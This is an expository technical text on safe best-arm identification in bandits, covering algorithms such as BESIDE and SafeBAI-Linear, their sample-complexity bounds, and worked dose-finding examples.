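In *Feasible Arm Identification*, Katz-Samuels and Scott (2018) study how to sort every option into permitted and forbidden with a fixed number of measurements. Each measurement gives several readings at once, and an option is permitted if its vector of means satisfies a known set of linear inequalities. For two of their three algorithms, the error guarantees match a lower bound up to constants. But even an optimal sorting method takes unnecessary measurements when the goal is to find a single best option. In *Top Feasible Arm Identification* (2019), the same researchers look for the m best permitted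 options directly. Their methods beat the two-stage approach of sorting first and then searching among the permitted options, both in theory and in experiments. However, the bound for their most general method exceeds the lower bound by a factor of order D log K, for K options with D readings each.

### How BESIDE chooses its measurements

A learner does not know at the start which proof will be easier. Camilleri and colleagues' algorithm, BESIDE (short for "best safe arm identification"), determines this as it takes measurements. It assumes that the reward and all m hazards are linear in known features, and each measurement gives noisy readings of the reward and every hazard. The options it can measure may differ from those it must choose between.

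BESIDE works in rounds of three phases each and halves its tolerance every round until it reaches the user's target accuracy ε.

Phase 1 plans the hazard measurements. For each option, BESIDE uses last round's estimates to add up how far the option is from the limit, how badly it breaks the limit, and how far its reward is below the best certified option's. It then looks for the smallest number of measurements, and the best way to divide them, that reduces the error in each option's estimated hazard to about a hundredth of that sum plus the current tolerance. An option that is clearly safe, clearly unsafe or clearly inferior has a large sum, so a rough estimate of its hazard is enough.

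In phase 2, BESIDE takes these measurements and estimates the safety gaps. Earlier methods used least squares and had to round the planned shares to whole numbers of samples, which can add a number of samples polynomial in the dimension d to every round. BESIDE avoids this rounding by drawing its samples at random according to the shares and using an estimator that tolerates outliers. It then certifies the options whose estimated safety gap is large compared with the error.

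In phase 3, BESIDE refines the reward estimates by making new measurements of how the other options' rewards differ from that of a certified option. It takes few measurements of options that phase 2 has shown to be very unsafe. Phase 1 of the next round then uses the new optimality gaps.

After the last round, BESIDE compares rewards once more among the options it can certify to within ε, and returns the best of them.

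### How many measurements BESIDE needs

Theorem 1 of Camilleri and colleagues proves that BESIDE meets their safe-output requirement, with a tolerance of ε for both reward and hazard. The number of measurements is at most the sum of two terms, up to factors logarithmic in 1/ε and a smaller additive term. With a single hazard and n options to choose between, they are:

safety term: log(n/δ) · max_{e ≥ ε} min_λ max_z zᵀA(λ)⁻¹z / (|s(z)| + [Δ_e(z)]₊ + e)²

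optimality term: log(n/δ) · max_{e ≥ ε} min_λ max_z (z − z*)ᵀA(λ)⁻¹(z − z*) / ([−s(z)]₊ + [Δ_e(z)]₊ + e)²

Here λ gives the share of measurements for each measurable option, A(λ) is the resulting matrix, z* is the best safe option, and [u]₊ is the larger of u and 0. Δ_e(z) is how far the reward of z falls below that of the best option with a safety gap of at least e.

The safety term reflects the sampling needed to determine which options are safe. Its denominator includes Δ_e(z), so an option with a much lower reward than the best adds little, even if its hazard is very close to the limit. The optimality term reflects the sampling needed to compare rewards. Its denominator includes the amount by which z exceeds the limit, so a very unsafe option adds little, even if its reward is close to the best.

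The tolerance e matters because only certified options can serve as benchmarks. At a coarse tolerance, the learner can certify only options well below the limit, and these may have poor rewards. As e shrinks, better benchmarks become available and inferior options are easier to rule out, but certifying the benchmarks takes more measurements. BESIDE passes through every tolerance from coarse to fine, so the bound is determined by the tolerance that requires the most measurements.

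In the three-option example, the total is proportional to 4 + 4 + 2, as expected. A tolerance of ε = 0.4 is enough because only option 1 has both a reward of at least 0.6 and a hazard of at most 1.4. If no option is near the limit, the bound reduces to the known lower bound for ordinary linear best-arm identification, apart from smaller terms.

### Why hazards and rewards need different measurements

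The learner must estimate the full value of an option's hazard to compare it with the limit, but comparing two options' rewards requires estimating only their difference, in which anything the options have in common cancels. Measurements that are useful for one of these comparisons can be nearly useless for the other.

Camilleri and colleagues construct a case in which the learner can measure two coordinates separately and must choose between z₁ = (0.25, 0.5) and z₂ = (0.75, 0.5 + α), where α is small. The reward is the first coordinate and the hazard is the second, but the learner does not know this. The hazard limit is 0.5 + α/2. Since z₂ has the higher reward, the learner can rule it out only by proving that its hazard exceeds the limit.

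The options differ by 0.5 in the first coordinate and by only α in the second. With α = 0.01, the best plan for estimating the difference between the options puts 98% of the measurements on the first coordinate, so the learner gets very little information about the second, which determines whether z₂ is safe. The best plan for estimating hazards puts about 40% on the second coordinate. To prove z₂ unsafe, the difference plan needs about 9 times as many measurements as the hazard plan, and about 80 times as many when α = 0.001.

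Their Proposition 1 gives the general rates. In this example, any algorithm that uses only difference plans needs on the order of 1/ε³ measurements, while BESIDE needs about 1/ε². In another two-option example, an algorithm that uses only hazard plans needs on the order of 1/ε^1.5, while BESIDE needs about 1/ε. At ε = 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms, BESIDE needs 100 times fewer measurements in the first example and 10 times fewer in the second. These specially built examples prove that neither kind of plan is always enough by itself, but not that the loss is this large in typical problems.

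### Experiments with BESIDE

Camilleri and colleagues compared BESIDE with a two-stage baseline that estimates every safety gap to a set accuracy, then looks for the best option among those it found safe. In one test, the options were unrelated and all safe, but the best was hard to certify and the second-best was easy. With 100 options, BESIDE needed about half as many samples as the baseline. It also needed fewer on randomly generated linear problems.

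They then applied the idea to training classifiers, where taking a measurement means requesting the correct label of one example. Requesting a label cannot do harm, so it is natural to assume that examples can be sampled without restriction. They sought the most accurate classifier with a limited false discovery rate, which is the share of examples marked positive that are negative.

BESIDE has far too many possible classifiers to plan over, and Camilleri and colleagues call its exact planning step impractical for large problems. As a shortcut, their learner adds random noise to its existing labels, trains several classifiers on the noisy copies, and plans its next requests as if these were the only candidates. Half of the requests follow a hazard plan and half a difference plan.

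The Adult data set contains 48,842 records and is used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. On this data set, the shortcut needed about half as many labels as random selection to reach a given false discovery rate. On the German Credit data set, it needed about half as many to reach a given precision. Theorem 1 does not cover the shortcut. Because the shortcut was compared with random selection, the results also do not show how much of the reduction in labels came from balancing the two kinds of proof and how much came from choosing examples actively.

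### What an oracle would need

Camilleri and colleagues also prove a lower bound for any algorithm that finds the exact best safe option with probability at least 1 − δ. With Gaussian noise of variance 1 and one hazard, it needs on average at least log(1/(2.4δ)) times

min_λ max { z*ᵀA(λ)⁻¹z* / s(z*)², max_{z ≠ z*} min { zᵀA(λ)⁻¹z / [−s(z)]₊², (z − z*)ᵀA(λ)⁻¹(z − z*) / [Δ(z)]₊² } }

Here Δ(z) is the ordinary optimality gap, and a fraction with a zero denominator counts as infinite. The first part measures the sampling needed to certify the best option, and the inner minimum measures the sampling needed to rule out each rival by the easier proof.

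The proof considers false hypotheses under which some rival option z is the best safe one. If z is in fact both unsafe and inferior, such a hypothesis must be wrong about both z's hazard and z's reward, so measurements of either one provide evidence against it. The total evidence is the sum of these two parts, so the larger part is at least half of it. A learner that shows only that z is unsafe or only that it is inferior, whichever is easier, therefore loses at most a factor of two.

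BESIDE does not reach this bound in general, and Camilleri and colleagues suspect that the bound is too low. It is the number of samples an oracle needs to check an answer when it already knows the best option and the easier proof against each rival. A real learner has to work on both proofs until one succeeds, and the order in which it examines the options affects how many samples it needs. Camilleri and colleagues conjecture that a different proof technique would raise the bound close to the number of samples BESIDE needs.

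The difference can be large. Suppose the best option has a reward of 1 and a safety gap of only 0.01, and the only other safe option has a reward of 0.2 and a wide safety gap. Many other options have a reward of 0.6 but exceed the limit by 0.01. Until BESIDE certifies the best option, its benchmark has a reward of 0.2, so it can't rule out the 0.6 options as inferior and keeps measuring their hazards. Each of them adds about 1/0.02² = 2,500 to the safety term just before the best option is certified. An oracle would certify the best option first, and ruling out each 0.6 option would then add only about 1/0.4², or 6.

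### Separate tests for reward and hazard

In this example, a learner could do much better without an oracle. A few measurements would show that one option has by far the highest reward, and the learner could then concentrate on testing whether it is safe. Cai and Kandasamy (2025) build their algorithm in *Constrained Best Arm Identification with Tests for Feasibility* around this idea.

In their setting, each test measures either an option's performance or one of its N hazards. In drug discovery, for example, potency, toxicity and solubility require separate experiments. The options are unrelated, and every test counts toward the learner's total. To certify an option as safe, the learner has to test all N hazards, so the total is a sum of terms on the order of 1/(safety gap)², one for each hazard. It can rule an option out as unsafe by showing that the option breaks a single limit, and this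 takes the fewest tests for the limit that the option exceeds by most.

Cai and Kandasamy give a lower bound on the average number of tests. The bound is 2 log(1/(2.4δ)) times the sum of the difficulty of fully certifying the best option, the difficulty of separating it from the next-best safe one, and, for every other option, the difficulty of the easier of the two proofs against it.

The algorithm keeps a short list of options that could still have the highest performance among those not yet ruled out, whether or not they are safe. In each round it tests the performance of two of these, the one with the highest average and the one with the highest upper confidence bound among the rest. If either is not yet certified safe, the algorithm also tests whichever of its hazards looks most likely to break its limit. It permanently drops an option when a test proves the option unsafe or when the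 option's performance is clearly below that of a certified one.

As δ shrinks, the average number of tests matches the lower bound up to constants and logarithms. Cai and Kandasamy report that this match holds for every δ when each option has one hazard. With several hazards, there is a gap for options the learner should rule out as unsafe, because the learner has to search for the broken limit, which an oracle would already know. How many tests this search requires remains an open question.

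The match for a single hazard bears on the conjecture of Camilleri and colleagues, because a learner that receives both readings at once could run the same algorithm and ignore the reading it did not choose. Such a learner can therefore come close to the oracle when the options are unrelated and have one hazard, so the gap in the example above is a weakness of BESIDE's bound. The conjecture may still hold where options share information or have several hazards.

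Cai and Kandasamy simulated a drug trial using the published results of a rheumatoid arthritis study that tested four doses of secukinumab and a placebo. The probability of any adverse event had to stay below 0.5 and the probability of infection below 0.25. Only the 150 mg dose met both limits. It was effective with probability 0.465, compared with 0.469 for the 75 mg dose and 0.537 for the 300 mg dose.

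A learner that ranked the doses by effectiveness first would need on the order of 1/0.004² = 62,500 tests to separate 75 mg from 150 mg. But 75 mg caused adverse events with probability 0.612, so a learner can prove it unsafe with on the order of 1/0.112², or about 80, tests. By Cai and Kandasamy's formula, all five treatments together require on the order of 1,730 tests, about 1,410 of them to certify the 150 mg dose, which is close to both limits. Their algorithm used the fewest tests of the methods they plotted. They left out the method that ranks by performance first because it did so poorly.

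Cai and Kandasamy's adaptive algorithm doesn't always need the fewest samples. In a synthetic problem where every rival had a higher reward but was clearly unsafe, it needed 1.7 times as many as a method that tested safety first, a larger gap than their phrase "slightly worse" suggests. When all the options were safe, it needed 1.2 times as many as a method that tested performance first. But each of these fixed-order methods needed more than three times as many samples as the adaptive algorithm on the problem that suited the other, and on a mixed problem they needed 4.0 and 3.5 times as many. A user who doesn't know which kind of problem they have is better off with the adaptive algorithm. The figures are averages over only ten runs.

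### Fixed budgets and mixtures of options

The methods so far stop when they have enough evidence. With a fixed budget of T measurements, the learner has to make a recommendation at the end, even if it hasn't certified any option. *Asymptotically Optimal Linear Best Feasible Arm Identification with Fixed Budget* (Bian and Tan, 2025) shows that in the linear model with Gaussian noise, the error probability can fall roughly as exp(−ΓT), and that no method can achieve a larger Γ. Γ is the evidence per measurement against the false world that is hardest to exclude, when the measurements are allocated in the best possible way.

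The algorithm repeatedly samples a plausible alternative in which the current favourite is not the best safe option. It then takes more measurements of the options that best distinguish such alternatives from its current estimates. The guarantee concerns large T, and Γ depends on the unknown gaps, so a user with a fixed budget can't tell from the theorem how likely the recommended option is to be unsafe.

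Das and Basu (2024), in *Learning to Explore with Lagrangians for Bandits under Unknown Constraints*, let the answer be a mixture of options and limit only its average hazards, so the mixture can still include unsafe options. In their simulations, the constraint made some problems harder than ordinary best-arm identification and others easier. A constraint can make a problem easier for the same reason that option 2 in the table takes 4 measurements instead of 400.

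Das and Basu prove that, as δ shrinks, one of their two algorithms needs no more samples than the best method for known constraints. This is surprising, because in the lower bounds of Camilleri and colleagues and of Cai and Kandasamy, the number of samples needed to certify the answer also grows with log(1/δ). Das and Basu accept a mixture whose reward is slightly below the best, which allows staying a little further from the limit, but such a small allowance should not eliminate the extra samples needed for certification. Their algorithm also recommends a mixture from an optimistic set that includes some forbidden mixtures along with the permitted ones. The result needs checking before anyone relies on it for safety.

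### Whether constraints make the worst case harder

Camilleri and colleagues claim that finding the best safe option is, in the worst case, no harder than finding the best option without constraints, however many constraints there are. When the learner can measure the same options it chooses between, BESIDE needs at most on the order of (d/ε²)(log(mn) + log(1/δ)) measurements for n options with d features and m constraints. In the hardest known cases without constraints, n is about 2^d and every method needs on the order of d²/ε² measurements. For that n, BESIDE's bound has the same dependence on d and ε.

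Each measurement gives a reading of the reward and of every hazard, so a plan that estimates the reward of every option to within ε also estimates all the hazards to within ε. The extra hazards add only log(m), through the union bound. If each reading required a separate test, as in the setting of Cai and Kandasamy, certifying the best option would take more tests with every added constraint.

The claim compares the hardest constrained problem with the hardest unconstrained one, so adding a constraint to a given problem can still increase the number of measurements needed. Suppose two options have rewards of 1.0 and 0.6, and the better one has a hazard of 0.95 with a limit of 1. Comparing the rewards takes on the order of 1/0.4², or about 6, measurements, but certifying that the better option is within the limit takes on the order of 1/0.05² = 400. At an accuracy of ε = 0.05, the hardest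 unconstrained problem with two options also takes on the order of 400, so this increase doesn't show up in a worst-case comparison.

The claim also depends on the tolerance, since a user who needs a strict limit has to run BESIDE with c − ε in place of c. Finally, the claim assumes that the learner can measure the most informative options, including unsafe ones. *Multi-Metric Adaptive Experimental Design Under a Fixed Budget with Validation* (Zhang, Fiez and colleagues, 2025) describes BESIDE as constraining exploration, but Camilleri and colleagues allow unsafe measurements and leave safe exploration in their setting as an open problem.

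## Finding the best drug when effect and toxicity grow in proportion to dose

A doctor can't run BESIDE in a drug trial, because it would give some patients toxic doses. Wang and colleagues study a dosing trial in which every dose has to be safe. Their model is simple enough that they can derive both an algorithm and a lower bound on the number of patients any algorithm needs.

Drug i of K has an unknown effect r_i and an unknown toxicity h_i per unit of dose, both positive, and the noise in each reading has a known variance σ². The drug's largest safe dose is c/h_i, which gives its best safe effect, c·r_i/h_i. The learner starts from a known safe dose of each drug and has to name the drug for which this effect is highest. Each drug may also have a cap, a dose that the learner can't exceed even if a higher one would be safe.

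Without caps, the ranking depends only on the ratio r_i/h_i, so a weak drug can rank above a potent one if it is much less toxic. In the earlier two-drug example, the ratio is 1 for drug A and 0.6 for drug B.

An error of ε in an average reading at dose a becomes an error of ε/a in the slope. The learner should therefore sample at the highest dose it can certify as safe and use the readings to certify a higher one.

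### How SafeBAI-Linear raises the dose

Wang and colleagues call their algorithm SafeBAI-Linear. It works in batches of patients called epochs, numbered ℓ = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the permitted error ε halves each time, from 1/2 to 1/4 to 1/8. In each epoch, the learner takes these steps for every drug it has not yet eliminated:

1. It gives the current dose a to 2σ² log(8Kℓ²/δ)/ε² patients, rounded up. This is enough for the average effect and the average toxicity each to be within ε of the truth, with high probability.
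2. It divides both averages by a to get estimates r̂ and ĥ of the two slopes, each with an error of at most ε/a.
3. It raises the dose to c/(ĥ + ε/a), which is the largest safe dose if the toxicity slope is as high as the data allow. The new dose never goes below the starting dose or above the cap.
4. It bounds the drug's best safe effect from both sides. The lower bound is the new dose times r̂ − ε/a, the lowest effect slope that the data allow. For the upper bound, it multiplies r̂ + ε/a by c/(ĥ − ε/a), a dose at least as high as the largest safe one. The learner uses this higher dose only in the calculation and never gives it to anyone.
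5. It eliminates the drug if its upper bound is below the lower bound of some other drug.

The learner stops when one drug is left. It can rule out a drug without finding that drug's largest safe dose, as long as it shows that no safe dose could beat the leading drug.

In step 4, ε/a may be larger than ĥ in early epochs. The data are then consistent with a toxicity slope of zero and put no upper limit on the safe dose, so the learner should use the cap, or infinity if there is no cap. Wang and colleagues' printed formula would give a negative dose in this case, and a program that followed it literally could eliminate the best drug in the first epoch.

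### Why the next dose is always safe

Suppose the average toxicity at the current dose a is within ε of its true mean. Then:

- the true slope h is at most ĥ + ε/a;
- so the new dose c/(ĥ + ε/a) is at most c/h;
- and c/h is the largest safe dose.

The starting dose is safe by assumption, and a cap can only lower the dose. So every dose in the trial is safe unless some average differs from its mean by more than ε.

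The union bound limits the probability of such a miss. Step 1 uses enough patients that, for one drug in epoch ℓ, the average toxicity misses by more than ε with probability at most δ/(4Kℓ²). The sum of 1/ℓ² over all epochs is about 1.64, so the toxicity averages of all K drugs contribute at most 0.41δ. The effect averages also contribute at most 0.41δ, so the total probability of a miss is at most 0.82δ.

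If every average stays within its margin of error, the learner also picks the best drug. That drug's upper bound is then at least its best safe effect, and no other drug's lower bound exceeds that effect, so the learner never eliminates it. Safety and correctness depend on the same event, so Wang and colleagues can guarantee both together with probability 1 − δ.

The learner chooses each dose using earlier readings, which would usually require wider confidence intervals. SafeBAI-Linear avoids this by estimating the slopes only from the current epoch's patients, whose noise is independent of the dose already chosen. Discarding the older readings loses little data, because the earlier epochs together have at most about a third as many patients as the current one.

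The proof relies on proportionality because the learner measures toxicity at one dose and extrapolates along a straight line to a higher, untried dose. If toxicity rose faster than the line, the new dose could be an overdose even if the measurements were perfect.

### A trial worked by hand

Suppose a drug has a toxicity slope of 1, a limit of 1 and a starting dose of 0.2, and every estimate happens to be exact. After the first epoch, the error bound on the slope is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, so the learner can certify a dose of 1/(1 + 2.5), or about 0.29. The second epoch halves the error bound on the average and uses the higher dose, which gives 1/(1 + 0.25/0.29), or about 0.53. The next doses are 0.81 and 0.93. Each epoch takes slightly more than four times as many patients as the one before, with the small excess due to the logarithm.

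Real estimates have errors, and in the worst case the error bounds allow, every estimate of the toxicity slope is too high by ε/a. The dose then stays at 0.2 for the first epoch and afterwards follows the same sequence one epoch late.

While the dose is far below the limit, ε/a is much larger than the slope, so the new dose is roughly c·a/ε. With c = 1, the dose is multiplied by about 2, then 4, then 8 in successive epochs. A learner that started at 0.001 would reach 0.94 after the fifth epoch if its estimates were exact. Near the limit, each further epoch only about halves the remaining distance.

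The table follows both drugs in the two-drug example, again with exact estimates. Both start at a dose of 0.2, with no caps. The noise variance is 1 and δ = 0.05.

| Epoch | ε | Patients per drug | New dose of A | New dose of B | Bounds on A's best safe effect | Bounds on B's best safe effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 47 | 0.29 | 0.25 | −0.43 to ∞ | −0.40 to ∞ |
| 2 | 1/4 | 229 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.07 to 15 | −0.04 to 3.8 |
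| 3 | 1/8 | 1,020 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.62 to 1.61 | 0.32 to 1.02 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 4,373 | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.86 to 1.17 | 0.49 to 0.73 |

After the fourth epoch, B's upper bound of 0.73 is below A's lower bound of 0.86, so the learner eliminates B and names A as the best drug. No patient received more than 0.55 units of B, although up to 0.67 would have been safe. The trial used 5,669 patients per drug, or 11,338 in all. With the worst estimates the error bounds allow, it would stop one epoch later, after 48,150 patients.

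A learner that knew both largest safe doses and the gap between the drugs could find the best drug with 440 patients by comparing averages. In SafeBAI-Linear, the fourth epoch alone has about 20 times as many patients per drug as that plan. A factor of about 10 comes from the smaller error, 1/16 instead of 0.2. The error must be smaller because mistakes about toxicity add to mistakes about effect, and because the learner tries only errors that are powers of one half. The remaining factor of 2 comes from the larger logarithm, which covers every epoch and both kinds of reading.

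### How many patients any learner needs

Theorem 1 of Wang and colleagues gives a lower bound on the average number of patients. For Gaussian noise of variance 1 and no caps, it is

(2/3) · log(1/(2.4δ)) · Σ (1 + r\*²/h\*² + r_i²/h_i²) / Δ_i²

The sum runs over the losing drugs, Δ_i is the best drug's best safe effect minus drug i's, and r\* and h\* are the best drug's slopes. In the two-drug example with δ = 0.05, the logarithm is 2.12, the numerator is 1 + 1 + 0.36 = 2.36, and the squared gap is 0.16, so the bound is about 21 patients. If the numerator were just 1, as in the usual 1/gap² law, the bound would be about 9.

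The extra ratios arise because the learner must also estimate each drug's largest safe dose. Suppose it samples drug i at that dose. If the average effect is too high by a small amount e, the estimate of the best safe effect is also too high by e. If the average toxicity is too high by e, the learner underestimates the largest safe dose, and its estimate of the best safe effect is too low by about e·r_i/h_i. For example, a toxicity average of 1.1 instead of 1.0 lowers the estimate for drug A from 1.0 to 0.91 and the estimate for drug B from 0.60 to 0.55. Toxicity errors therefore change this estimate most for a drug with a large effect relative to its toxicity.

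To prove the theorem, Wang and colleagues consider three false worlds for each losing drug. In each one that drug would win or tie, so the learner needs enough evidence to rule it out. For drug B they are:

- an effect slope of 1.5 instead of 0.9, which takes about 26.5 patients on drug B to rule out;
- a toxicity slope of 0.9 instead of 1.5, which also takes about 26.5;
- a toxicity slope of 0.5, which takes about 9.5.

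The 21 in the theorem is the average of the three numbers. Including the world with the lowest toxicity slope weakens the bound, because that world is never the hardest to rule out, but it also adds the term r_i²/h_i², which makes the formula match the one for the algorithm.

A bound of 21 is much too low for this example. It counts only the patients who receive the losing drug, and in each false world only that drug differs from the truth. For two ordinary options with means of 1.0 and 0.6, the bound of Garivier and Kaufmann was 132 samples. That bound also applies to the dosing trial, because a learner that knew both toxicity slopes would still have to compare effects of 1.0 and 0.6.

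The same method gives a higher minimum number of patients when the toxicity slopes are unknown. In the hardest false world, drug A has an effect of 0.88 and a toxicity of 1.10 at a dose of 1, and drug B has an effect of 0.72 and a toxicity of 0.90 at a dose of two thirds. The drugs then tie, with a best safe effect of 0.8 each. Each mean differs from the truth by about 0.1, and a patient supplies 0.0122 units of evidence against this world, compared with 0.02 when toxicity is known. Every learner therefore needs at least about 217 patients on average. Theorem 1 is more useful for showing how the number of patients grows as the gap shrinks than for predicting the size of a trial.

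### A bound for a learner with more freedom

Theorem 1 also holds for a stronger learner than the one in the trial. This learner receives a list of permitted doses that includes every safe dose of every drug, so it can give its first patient the largest safe dose without working up from a low one.

The learner must not be able to deduce the toxicity slopes from the list of permitted doses. If the highest permitted dose were guaranteed to be the largest safe dose, the learner could divide the toxicity limit by that dose to get the slope without taking any toxicity readings. Wang and colleagues prevent this by permitting the doses without guaranteeing that they are safe. The learner must identify the right drug even when some of the permitted doses are toxic.

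The extra ratios in the bound apply even to a learner that can skip the slow increase in dose, so they don't measure the effect of caution during the trial. Raising the dose slowly could only add to the number of patients needed, and the theorem doesn't establish how many it would add.

### How close SafeBAI-Linear comes

Corollary 1 of Wang and colleagues answers this for the case where every cap is unsafe or there are no caps. With probability at least 1 − δ, SafeBAI-Linear gives only safe doses, names the best drug and uses at most this many patients, up to constants and logarithmic factors:

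log(K/δ) · Σ [ (1 + r\*²/h\*² + r_i²/h_i²)/Δ_i² + max{1/c⁸, C·ξ(1/(a_i h_i)), C·ξ(1/(a\*h\*))} ]

Here a_i and a\* are the starting doses of drug i and the best drug, C depends only on the limit, and ξ(x) = 2^(4√log₂x) for x ≥ 2.

The term with the gap is the same as in the lower bound, and the maximum is an additional term that doesn't depend on the gap. As the gap shrinks, only the first term grows, and it grows without limit. For small gaps, the safe learner therefore needs about as many patients as the stronger one, up to constants and logarithms. This makes sense because the safe learner has to raise the dose gradually only once for each drug. After that, it samples close to the largest safe dose, where the stronger learner would also sample.

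The function ξ comes from the accelerating increase in dose. The dose grows by factors of about 2, 4, 8 and so on, so reaching a dose x times as high takes a number of epochs proportional to the square root of log x. The number of patients quadruples with each epoch, so ξ(x) grows faster than any power of log x but more slowly than any power of x. A very low starting dose therefore requires fewer additional patients than one might expect.

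When the gap is not small, the maximum can be much larger than the gap part. In the two-drug example, C is about 50 and ξ is about 68 for a starting dose of 0.2, so the maximum is about 3,400, while the gap part is about 15. The gap part is larger only when the gap is below about 0.03. Wang and colleagues' description of their algorithm's sample complexity as "near-optimal" therefore applies to hard comparisons between similar drugs.

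The constants are also large. Wang and colleagues give an explicit bound in the appendix before dropping the constants, and for the two-drug example it is about 5.2 million patients. Their proof guarantees a high enough dose only from the eighth epoch onwards, however easy the problem is. The direct calculation above shows that 48,150 patients are enough, so most of the excess comes from the proof rather than the algorithm.

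The same is true of the term 1/c⁸, which equals 100 million when the limit is 0.1. A low limit slows the learner down because the readings at permitted doses are small compared with the noise. But if the limit and the starting doses in the two-drug example were all ten times lower, a learner with exact estimates would stop after seven epochs instead of four, and the last epoch would have about 72 times as many patients as before. The eighth power comes from a convenient but crude inequality in the proof.

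A cap M_i on drug i is safe if it is below the largest safe dose. The best safe effect is then M_i·r_i, and the exact toxicity slope no longer matters. When the caps on both the best drug and its rival are safe, the gap part of the bound shrinks to 1/Δ_i², as in ordinary best-arm identification. However, the learner doesn't know at the start whether a cap is safe, so Theorem 2 adds the term (M_i h_i/c)²/(c − M_i h_i)² for each safe cap. With a toxicity slope of 1 and a limit of 1, this term is 1 for a cap of 0.5 but 361 for a cap of 0.95, because a cap so close to the limit is hard to distinguish from an unsafe one. The learner may eliminate a drug before confirming that its cap is safe, so the bound can overstate the number of samples needed. Wang and colleagues do not prove a matching lower bound for trials with caps.

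### A test against two rival algorithms

Wang and colleagues simulated trials with 5, 10 and 20 drugs. The toxicity limit was 1, the noise variance was 0.5, and every drug had a starting dose of 0.1 and a cap of 1.5. Each trial included drugs A and B from the two-drug example. All the other drugs had an effect slope of 1 and a toxicity slope of 5, so their best safe effect was only 0.2.

Wang and colleagues compared SafeBAI-Linear with two algorithms designed for other goals. Moradipari, Amani and colleagues (2019) developed the first, Safe-LTS, in *Safe Linear Thompson Sampling with Side Information* to collect as much reward as possible while keeping every action safe. In each round, the learner adds random noise to its estimate of the effect slopes and uses the result to choose the best action among those that are safe under every toxicity slope in its confidence region. Moradipari and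 colleagues prove that its regret grows at the same rate as it does in the ordinary version, which has no safety limit. The second was SafeOpt, the Gaussian process method of Sui and colleagues, which Wang and colleagues ran with a linear kernel and 50 evenly spaced doses per drug.

Neither algorithm includes a rule for stopping and naming the best drug, so Wang and colleagues added one to each. They gave Safe-LTS a rule like SafeBAI-Linear's, but with Safe-LTS's own confidence intervals. They stopped SafeOpt once it had found all the safe doses that might be optimal and one drug's lower confidence bound was above every other drug's upper bound.

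All three algorithms found the best drug in every run, and none gave an unsafe dose. The number of patients needed grew linearly with the number of drugs, and SafeBAI-Linear needed far fewer than the other two. In the trials with 10 drugs, its provisional choice of drug and dose also improved fastest. Wang and colleagues suggest that the other algorithms waste patients finding the largest safe doses of inferior drugs.

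SafeBAI-Linear avoids this waste. According to its formulas, a learner with exact estimates drops all the highly toxic drugs after the third epoch, having tried them only at doses up to 0.13, two thirds of the largest safe dose. Only A and B remain for the much larger fourth epoch. Ignoring logarithms, a trial with 20 drugs therefore needs only about 2.4 times as many patients as a trial with 5.

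The size of the advantage depends partly on the added stopping rules. SafeOpt could stop only after finding all the possibly optimal doses, which is more than the task requires. Moradipari and colleagues' confidence intervals for Safe-LTS widen with the square root of the number of slopes, because they cover all the slopes at once and allow for actions that combine several of them. Narrower intervals are enough in a trial where each patient gets a single drug, and Wang and colleagues used such intervals for SafeOpt. If Wang and colleagues kept the original formula for Safe-LTS, its intervals with 20 drugs were more than four times as wide as necessary, which alone would multiply the number of patients by about 20.

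Like other algorithms that minimise regret, Safe-LTS also gathers evidence against inferior options slowly. The experiment shows that adding a stopping rule to a safe algorithm built for another goal is a poor way to identify the best drug. It does not show how SafeBAI-Linear would compare with another algorithm built for identification, and all the simulated drugs followed the proportional model exactly.

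## When only the direction of the dose response is known

Few drugs act in exact proportion to their dose. Wang and colleagues therefore study a second version of the dosing trial, in which the learner knows only that a higher dose is never less effective and always more toxic. Let f_i(a) be the average effect of drug i at dose a, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let g_i(a) be its average toxicity. The learner also knows that toxicity rises by at most 1 unit per unit of dose and has a safe starting dose for each drug. The task is still to name the drug with the highest effect at a safe dose.

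In the proportional model, readings at a low dose bound the effect at every higher dose, so SafeBAI-Linear can drop a weak drug long before reaching its largest safe dose. Without proportionality, a learner that gives only safe doses can't drop a weak drug this early.

### Why safe doses give no upper bound

Measurements at doses already certified safe still give a lower bound on a drug's best safe effect, because that effect is at least as large as the effect at any of those doses. But the learner needs an upper bound to eliminate the drug.

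Suppose a rival drug has a best safe effect of 0.6. The learner is testing another drug, whose toxicity happens to equal its dose, with a limit of 1. It has worked its way up to a dose of 0.98 and found an effect of 0.4 at every dose so far. Two response curves fit these readings equally well:

- the effect is 0.4 at every dose;
- the effect is 0.4 up to a dose of 0.98, then climbs to 0.9 at a dose of 1.

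The rival is the best drug under the first curve but not under the second. The readings have the same distribution under both, so no learner can identify the best drug 95% of the time in both cases. Raising the dose to 0.99 doesn't help, because the climb could start there instead. The learner can't safely choose a dose of exactly 1 either, because it can't tell from noisy readings whether the toxicity is 1 or slightly higher.

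The problem would remain even if a bound on how fast the effect can rise excluded such a steep climb, which may seem contrived, because toxicity might level off. If toxicity rose by only 0.02 per unit of dose above a dose of 0.98, it would not reach the limit until a dose of 1.98. Between those doses, the effect could rise from 0.4 to 1 even if it can rise by at most 1 per unit.

### Measuring slightly above the limit

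Wang and colleagues get round this by letting the learner give doses with a toxicity of up to c + ε_safe, where the user chooses the tolerance ε_safe. A dose with a toxicity of at least c is at least as high as every safe dose. The effect never falls as the dose rises, so the effect at that dose is an upper bound on the drug's best effect at any safe dose.

"Safe" now means safe up to the tolerance ε_safe. Wang and colleagues state in their theorem that the algorithm will "only pull safe arms", but the supporting lemma proves only that toxicity stays at or below c + ε_safe. To eliminate a drug, the learner has to give it at a dose whose toxicity reaches or exceeds the limit c. In a trial with 20 drugs, it gives at least 19 of them at such a dose, even when all its estimates are accurate.

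A doctor who cannot accept this could lower the limit by ε_safe, as with any tolerant algorithm, but the learner could then miss a drug whose effect climbs steeply just below c.

### How SafeBAI-Monotonic finds the limit

The algorithm, SafeBAI-Monotonic, works in epochs and again halves the permitted error ε from each epoch to the next. The learner tests each dose it tries on a batch of about 2σ² log(8t²/δ)/ε² patients, where t counts the batches so far. With high probability, the average effect and toxicity measured in every batch are within ε of their true values.

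For each drug, the learner keeps a lower dose, which is always safe, and an upper dose, which it uses to find the upper bound. It raises the lower dose from a to

a + c − ĝ(a) − ε

where ĝ(a) is the average toxicity measured at a. The true toxicity at a is at most ĝ(a) + ε, so the increase is no larger than the remaining distance to the limit. Since toxicity rises by at most 1 per unit of dose, the new dose is also safe. The learner repeats this step while the measured toxicity is more than 2ε below the limit. After that, the error is too large for further steps to be worthwhile, and it waits for the next epoch.

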